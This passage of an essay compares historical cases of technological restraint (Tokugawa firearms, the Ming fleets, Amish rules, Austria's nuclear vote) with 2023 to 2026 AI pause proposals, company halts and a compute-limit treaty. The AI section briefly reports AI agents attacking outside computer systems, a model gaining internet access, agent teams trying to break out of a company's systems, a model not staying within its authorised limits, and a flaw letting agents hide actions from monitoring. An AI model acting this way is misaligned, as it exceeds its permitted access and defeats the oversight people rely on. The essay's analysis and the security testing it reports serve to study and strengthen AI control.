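Shiiba was hunting country, so its rate of nearly one gun for every two households was probably unusually high. Elsewhere, farmers needed guns to keep boar and deer off their crops. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that for most of the period people thought of guns as farm implements. Warriors did not despise guns. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, describes them as part of the ruling class's ceremonial display, and several shoguns were proud of their marksmanship.

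The government did restrict gun-making. From 1607 the smiths of Nagahama, a leading centre, needed official permission to fill orders, and they later received a stipend even if they made nothing. Production at Sakai, another centre, reached 3,883 guns in 1653 but had fallen to 500 a year or fewer by about 1700. Historians disagree about whether policy or peace caused the decline. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes Alexander Astroth's view that the shoguns ended gun-making deliberately, and that peace had not made guns irrelevant. Both probably contributed. The steepest falls followed stricter licensing rules, but lords would have resisted those rules much harder if they had still been at war.

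Perrin was right that Japan stopped improving its guns. The Japanese had known of flintlocks since 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but smiths kept making the older matchlocks. This was hardly restraint by the definition used here, because the shoguns were limiting other people's weapons while keeping their own, and they had no war in which better guns would have helped them.

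Enomoto gives a better example of restraint, though it concerns the use of guns and not their possession. Lords and peasants had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other. Peasants who rose up over taxes sometimes brought guns, but fired them only as signals. A lord who shot protesters risked losing his legitimacy. Either side might have gained by shooting first, so this was coordinated restraint. Harsh penalties supported it. A 1610 order threatened to kill everyone in a village that used weapons in a dispute over land or water.

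Villages also decided who could have a gun. Enomoto mentions a man who asked to keep his gun for another year, but his neighbours judged him selfish and gave it to someone they trusted. These controls weakened in the nineteenth century, when landless men formed armed gangs and villagers took up guns against them. Foreign warships then ended the isolation that had made old weapons good enough, and the shogunate fell within 15 years of their arrival.

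Perrin also thought Japan had proved that a society could be prosperous and civilised without economic growth. Watt (1979), in *A giant step back*, could not see how giving up guns would prove that, even if Japan had done so.

### The Ming treasure fleets

Between 1405 and 1433, the Chinese admiral Zheng He led seven expeditions to South-East Asia, India, Arabia and East Africa. The largest involved about 300 ships and nearly 30,000 people. Bailey's review in Reason quotes McKibben's conclusion that "a great people turned its back on a promising technology". In McKibben's version, the emperors burned the fleet, destroyed the records of the voyages and made it a capital offence to build a ship with more than two masts.

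This version runs together events that were decades apart, and some of them may not have happened. There is no good evidence that an emperor burned the fleet, and the ships more probably rotted. According to a later story, an official hid or destroyed the records in the 1470s to prevent another expedition. The limit on masts is usually dated to about 1500, nearly 70 years after the last voyage, when the government was trying to control smuggling and piracy. Its ban on private overseas trade dated from 1371, before the voyages began.

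Historians mostly explain the end of the voyages by money, war and rivalry at court. The Yongle emperor, who started them, was also fighting in Mongolia and Vietnam and building a new capital at Beijing. The fleets brought home envoys and exotic gifts, but probably cost far more than they earned. Beijing was close to the northern frontier, where the Mongols captured a later emperor in 1449, so defence on land took priority. After the Grand Canal reopened in 1415, grain could reach the capital by barge, so the government had less need for seagoing ships. Eunuchs of the imperial household ran the voyages, which the civil officials competing with them for influence considered a waste.

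Ending the voyages was therefore not restraint in the strict sense. Chinese merchants also kept sailing illegally, and in 1567 the government legalised much of their trade.

China's treasure voyages are useful evidence of what a single authority can do. The emperor who succeeded Yongle stopped the voyages in 1424, and his successor sent out the last fleet in 1431. In Europe, Christopher Columbus could take his plan to Spain after the king of Portugal turned it down. A project is much easier to stop when one ruler's refusal is final, but nobody else can then reverse the decision if it is a mistake.

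### How an Amish district decides

The Amish have no emperor, and no national church body either. Nolt, in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, counted more than 300,000 Amish in 2015, in nearly 2,200 church districts of roughly 16 to 20 households each. Each district has its own Ordnung, a code of conduct that is almost never written down. A new device usually goes through several stages:

1. A few members start using it, often for work, in a way the Ordnung does not clearly forbid. Others may already have watched what it did to their non-Amish neighbours, whom the Amish treat as a kind of experiment, according to CSPO's *We’re becoming a bit more Amish*.
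2. Members discuss it informally and consider what nearby districts think. The bishop can hurry or delay the question but cannot settle it alone.
3. The district reviews its Ordnung twice a year, before communion. Every baptised man and woman has an equal vote, and anyone who wants a change has to make the case for it.
4. The district accepts the device, forbids it or limits its use. Members who went ahead early may have to give it up.
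5. If circumstances change, members can raise the question again.

The Amish judge a device by how it would affect their community, and do not think machines are evil in themselves. Jameson Wetmore, who studies technology and society at Arizona State University, found that they mainly ask whether a device would strengthen or weaken their values and whether it would help them remain distinct from the society around them. Peaceful Societies, a website that summarises his 2007 article, quotes a minister who said they try to find out how inventions "will affect us as a people, as a community, as a church". *Technological Prudence* (Miller, 2011) summarises some of the values identified by the sociologist Donald Kraybill, including keeping work, worship and education in or near the home, and keeping relationships local and lasting.

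These questions explain rules that look arbitrary to outsiders. Most districts forbid electricity from the public grid but allow batteries, which Amish Studies' *Technology* (2013) describes as easier to control and less dependent on the outside world. A household using batteries has to decide what to connect, rather than having sockets in every room ready for any appliance. Many workshops run their tools on compressed air for a similar reason, since, as one minister told Wetmore, nobody had yet worked out how to run a television on it.

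### The telephone

Some Amish were early users of the telephone. In 1891 a newspaper in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, reported that local farmers were talking to each other using their barbed-wire fences as telephone lines, and an Amish Mennonite farmer later connected 15 homesteads. For years the churches made no rule about telephones. Then gossip over the lines caused a series of quarrels, and in 1910 Amish households in the county disconnected their telephones.

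The Amish had fairly specific objections to the telephone. A caller could not see the other person's face or clothes, and the telephone brought outsiders into the home. According to Peaceful Societies (2007), Kraybill explains that the Amish regarded using a telephone as an interruption to family life, not as immoral. It was also useful for some purposes, so several families would share one in a booth at the end of a lane. By 1950 most Old Order districts allowed this. A young Amish man told Miller, "If you walk a quarter mile, you don't use it as much."

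Mobile phones were harder for the Amish to deal with. Amish builders began using them in the early 1990s on sites that had no telephone lines, and many saw them as an extension of the telephones that businesses already had. Opposition grew after about 2007, when phones began to offer fast internet access. In 2014 an Amish businessman told a group of young people that individuals cannot consistently make good choices alone, and that a private device hides those choices from everyone who might help.

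The Amish have designed or adopted machines to meet this objection. Ems, in *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, describes a settlement that sent out about 100 building crews a day. The settlement adopted the "black-box phone", an ordinary desk telephone connected to the mobile network and powered from a car's cigarette lighter. It cannot send texts or reach the internet, the whole crew shares it, and it is too bulky to carry around. Some districts that Nolt visited had replaced their mobile phones with a similar wireless box. In 2005, a Mennonite inventor began selling a computer that could handle documents and invoices but had no internet connection, sound or games.

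The rules do not always work. Ems repeatedly met people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it, and one minister had a smartphone and a Facebook account. She saw this as members adapting the rules in conversation with their families and churches, not as hypocrisy. She may be right about many of them, but a rule against a device that fits in a pocket is also easier to break than one against a car or a power line, which neighbours can see.

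The Amish refusal of cars and grid electricity is the only one of McKibben's three cases that clearly meets all four conditions for restraint. The technology works, members would gain from it, a buggy is not a better substitute for a car, and the Amish refuse because of what the technology would do to their community. The practice has lasted for about a century, partly because districts keep revising the details. But the Amish decline to use things that other people invented and still make. They also hire drivers and sell to customers who telephone them, so their way of life does not show whether a society could do without the technology altogether.

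### Bailey's objection

Bailey answered McKibben that autocrats had imposed the Chinese and Japanese refusals. In his view, China's rulers wanted nothing to disturb their control, and Japan's warriors wanted to keep an equalising weapon away from peasants. He thought the Amish proved the opposite of what McKibben intended, because they choose for themselves and leave everyone else free to choose differently. McKibben had partly conceded the point about autocrats. *Please, sir, could I have less?*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of *Enough*, reports that he admitted only authoritarian governments have had even slight success in denying progress.

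Bailey was right about who made the decision in China. He accepted too much of Perrin's account of Japan, because peasants in Matsumoto had at least five times as many guns as the warriors. The peasants' understanding with their lords developed under a dictatorship, but the lords could not have created it by decree.

The Amish are also less free to leave than Bailey suggests. They join the church as adults, but most leave school at about 14, and Ems notes that being shunned after excommunication can be devastating. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Justice William Douglas argued in a partial dissent that the court should have asked what the children wanted. Parents who refuse a technology therefore refuse it for their children too. Bailey cannot easily object to this, because he would let parents choose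 their children's genes.

A more serious problem is that opting out does not protect people from what others do. Ems met an Amish furniture maker whose customers had moved their ordering online. He avoided the internet by using a service that turned emails into faxes. Nobody forced him to adopt anything, but he would have lost business without some way to handle online orders, and refusing became more expensive as other people went online.

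A country that rejects a technology cannot always avoid its effects. In November 1978 Austrians voted on whether to open their first nuclear power station, already built at Zwentendorf. Opponents won 50.5% of the vote, a margin of fewer than 30,000 votes, and the plant never opened. Eight years later, the Chernobyl accident gave Austria some of the heaviest fallout in Europe outside the Soviet Union.

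### Who may refuse for others

Austria is a better example for McKibben than Japan or China, because a whole country turned down a working technology in a free vote. Parliament banned nuclear power stations a month later, and the ban is still in force. This refutes the claim that only autocrats can refuse a technology on a society's behalf. But the result also bound the nearly half of voters who wanted the plant.

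Bailey's principle that each person should choose for himself works well when the choice affects only that person. When it affects others, any decision is imposed on someone, because a ban denies a benefit to those who want it and going ahead exposes those who object to a risk. Letting each person decide in such cases brings back the unilateralist's curse, while requiring everyone's consent would let one objector stop anything.

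A vote avoids both extremes but can still be unfair. Suppose 60 people in a town of 100 would each pay $10 to be rid of a technology, and the other 40 would each lose $100 without it. A ban would pass 60 to 40, even though it would cost the losers $4,000 and be worth only $600 to the winners. Compensating the losers could help, and so could a right to medical treatment that a majority cannot vote away. A majority could just as easily make the opposite mistake and accept a small convenience that does great harm to a few people.

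Democratic restraint would need to give a say to the people at risk and to those who would lose the benefit. The rule should also bind the people who make it. The shoguns kept their own guns, whereas the Old Order Mennonites of Lancaster County, a church related to the Amish, once forbade telephones only to their ministers. Regular review, like the Amish meetings before communion, would let people correct a mistaken refusal. A rule about something visible would be easier to enforce without intrusive surveillance.

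The Amish method would be hard to copy on a larger scale. Twenty households that share a religion can talk until nearly everyone agrees. A country of nine million people cannot, so it has to rely on the losing side accepting the result, as supporters of Austria's Zwentendorf reactor did. A national vote also excludes foreigners whom the decision affects, so Austrians could keep their own reactor closed but had no vote on Chernobyl.

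## Restraint in artificial intelligence

Joy and McKibben both named artificial intelligence among the technologies people should limit, and since 2023 researchers, companies and governments have argued openly about whether to do so. A country worried about AI is in much the same position as Austria was with nuclear power, because it can refuse to build the technology and still suffer from an accident elsewhere. AI also has enormous commercial value, unlike most of the weapons that governments gave up.

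People use the word "pause" for several different acts. They differ in what the developer gives up:

- A developer can pause training to fix its safeguards and then carry on, which costs it time.
- A developer can finish a model and withhold it from the public. It loses sales, but it still has the model, can use it internally, and has to guard it against theft.
- A developer can decline to build a capability at all. It loses everything the capability would have brought, and has nothing to guard.

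### Calls to pause, prohibit or slow down

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk started his own AI company that year.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to a six-month pause for safety research, but a weaker one to a pause for writing laws or negotiating with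 other countries, since neither requires studying a dangerous model.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep control of it, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. Tens of thousands of people signed, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. Because the statement sets conditions for lifting the ban, it calls for a moratorium in the strict sense, though one that might never end.

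In July 2026, employees of AI companies published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, described it as a call to prepare for a slowdown that might become necessary, which is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown.

Amodei took up the phrase in September. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because AI agents being tested at OpenAI and other companies had attacked outside computer systems. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but added that pacing "does not mean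 halting model training or technical progress".

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. The head of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips used for AI, disagreed. None of the laboratories specified how much slower the pace should be, so their endorsements did not require them to give anything up.

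### What the companies did

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It removed the promise in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning was a version of the objection that it is futile to refrain alone.

OpenAI stopped work twice later that year. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety work. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and developers reward its successes. OpenAI's account, *Path to Astra*, says that training to prepare new models for release stopped for two weeks and that the company delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

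The September pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access through a configuration error. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), which adds that the models now work without internet access.

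Both companies also withheld models. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that the delay had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post.

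On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. No security incident prompted the decision, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which Anthropic said it would extend if it was not satisfied by January.

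| Company | What it stopped | For how long | Kind of act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Release of Mythos | About four months | Withholding |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Pause to fix safeguards |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | Pause to fix safeguards |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date reported | Withholding |
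| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | Pause to fix safeguards |

No leading company has yet declined to build more capable AI, and the closest any have come is two conditional promises. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* quotes OpenAI as saying it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Each company would judge for itself whether its condition had been met, and deciding that it had would destroy much of its business.

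The pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes any restraint impossible. OpenAI stopped its most valuable work within days and without a promise from anyone else. It later said stopping had a "real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

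But all the completed halts were short enough for a leading company to survive, and Anthropic's February policy makes the size of its lead a factor in deciding whether to halt. These companies have shown that they can give up some of a lead for safety, but not that they would let a rival overtake them for good. Their motives were also mixed, because a company may be sued if its agents break into other people's computers and may have its models stolen if it fails to protect them.

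### How much time a pause buys

The length of a pause can be a poor measure of how much it slows AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with a forecasting model built at the AI Futures Project, a research group:

| Measure | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic puts off one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
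| A company waits 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks before AI can do all AI research; about 4 weeks before it can do nearly all office work |
| Every company waits 60 to 90 days | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months for the same two milestones |

The six-week pretraining delay has little effect in the model because research continues, so the company begins the training run with better methods. The waiting periods have a larger effect because they keep each new model from helping to build the next. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment, with an exception for safety work, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Lifland warns that his model's estimates are all very uncertain and that it slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Amodei accepted that continued research would make up for part of the six weeks, but by no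 means all of it.

Delays that outsiders cannot observe also do little to reassure rivals. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The best evidence of the change is a document Anthropic filed in October before selling shares to the public, which listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors. A false statement there could have had legal consequences, so the delay was probably real.

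Outside evaluators are meant to solve this problem. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness at OpenAI that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, but they had not verified OpenAI's repairs. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. In 2000, Joy expected companies to resist in the same way.

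Competitors who want to slow down together also have to worry that an agreement to hold back a product can look like an illegal cartel. The scientists who agreed to stop their experiments in 1974 did not have this worry. OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful, according to *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of a UA.News report.

The same report describes a suspicion that the companies want rules mainly to keep out smaller competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the argument over AI is public and most people are wary of the companies. The companies may also want a slower race to save money, since each new model costs far more than the last. If so, a joint slowdown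 would be less of a sacrifice than it appears and might be easier to maintain.

### Governments

President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. At the end of that month, he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies are to strengthen their internal controls and accept outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It mainly covers how companies supervise their work rather than how fast they do it.

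The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks. Neither promised to refrain from anything, but the channel could be a first step towards an agreement on restraint, since governments that will not tell each other about accidents are unlikely to admit each other's inspectors.

In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and others have proposed a national moratorium on new data centres, an idea McKibben supports. Violations would be easy to spot because a data centre can be the size of several football pitches. But a moratorium would restrain AI only indirectly. Existing data centres would keep running, companies could build abroad, and better methods would let developers do more with the chips they already had.

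Besides the waiting period, Amodei's proposed law would let a regulator block the training or use of a model that passed certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he gave no figures for these levels. OpenAI has suggested measuring them partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist admitted that laboratories calculate the score differently, so outsiders could not easily compare models from different companies.

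Lifland prefers to limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, and he thinks any slowdown within one country would be too short. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead. His plan resembles the conditional offer Fermi and Rabi wanted to make to the Soviet Union in 1949.

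### How a treaty would stop the most advanced work

The most detailed plan for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the two countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

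The treaty would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

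Inspectors would monitor specialised chips, which are the bottleneck in AI development. Governments would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and informants, and track new ones from the few factories that make them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building, where inspectors would check that they were running existing models and not training forbidden ones.

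A rough calculation shows why the limit on unmonitored chips matters. Suppose each H100 performs 10^15 useful operations a second. Sixteen of them would need

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) ≈ 62.5 million seconds

or about two years, to reach the prohibited level. They could reach the monitored level in about a week. A small hidden group could therefore easily avoid the approval process, but it would need great patience to break the main ban.

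The treaty also restricts research, because better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers to find forbidden work. Members could respond to violations with sanctions and, as a last resort, by disrupting a project themselves.

Scher and colleagues think this would work technically if governments adopted it today, but they accept that the political will does not exist.

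### The closing window

Peter Barnett, one of the researchers behind the treaty proposal, argues that governments may become willing to halt AI development only after they have lost the ability to do so. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he lists 15 developments that could make a halt harder or impossible. He classes four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse.

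Progress in training methods is among the five. Estimates of how quickly it reduces the computing power needed for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations to train today, a hundred times the treaty's limit. If research continued at the same rate, training would fall below the two thresholds after these times:

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Below the prohibited level | Below the monitored level |
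|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| Tenfold | 2 years | 4 years |
| Sixtyfold | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

Governments could keep lowering the thresholds, but they would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips. Eventually a single gaming graphics card might be enough, and tracking chips would no longer work.

Creating a dangerous model would be another turning point. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The largest published models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A government that deleted such a model could not prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy. The difference between withholding a model and declining to build one matters a great deal to Barnett, because a company that withholds a dangerous model has already made a halt much harder to verify.

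The reversible developments are mostly political, such as states refusing inspections or AI companies lobbying against restrictions. A new government could allow inspections, but nobody can take back a training method once it has been published.

Barnett wants governments to take steps that would keep restraint possible, though the steps are not restraint in themselves. Governments would record where chips are, require new chips to report their location, encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying it, and keep chip-making in a few places. He does not ask them to stop AI now.

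Nobody knows how many hidden chips would be too many, or which model would be the one that matters, so nobody can say when a halt will become unenforceable. Barnett partly acknowledges this weakness in his argument. Someone could have given the same warning in 2023, and by his own account a halt could still be enforced. But his proposals are much less burdensome than a halt, so they can be worth adopting even if he is wrong about the timing. His argument also raises a problem for Amodei's view of the 2023 letter. Waiting until models are advanced enough to be worth studying gives safety researchers better material, but it also brings developers closer to the point where nobody could enforce a halt.

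### Enforcement, liberty and lost benefits

A halt would require rival governments to let inspectors into places where they keep military secrets, including data centres. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those inspectors mostly counted missiles and launchers, while AI inspectors would have to establish what a chip was calculating without learning too much about permitted work. Smuggled chips would make inspection harder still.

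Enforcing the treaty by force is a more serious problem. Barnett thinks leaders frightened enough to halt their own AI development would also be frightened enough to act against a country that continued. That may be true, but bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could start the kind of catastrophe the treaty is supposed to prevent. The threat is most credible against weak countries, which are the least likely to build superintelligence.

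The treaty would also restrict what people may study. Governments would forbid some computer science research, keep track of the researchers who could do it, and question them regularly. Scher and colleagues admit that this creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, although they think the present course creates more. Watching large collections of chips is much less intrusive than watching every person, as in Bostrom's imagined panopticon. But as continued research made training cheaper, inspectors would have to look inside smaller businesses and eventually homes, so the difference would shrink and the objection would become stronger.

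The loss of benefits is the hardest drawback to estimate. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might last for decades. Patients would still have today's models, and a treaty could permit some training for narrow medical purposes, so their loss would depend on whether the cures require more capable general systems, which nobody knows. Bostrom's calculations about delay are subject to the same uncertainty.

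Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, a pause would delay AI's benefits, and he thinks safe AI is possible. A verifiable treaty that bound China would remove only the first reason. Mowshowitz has asked him whether he would want a pause that included everyone. His answer would show whether his disagreement with the treaty's supporters is about enforcement or about how dangerous AI is and how much people would lose by waiting.
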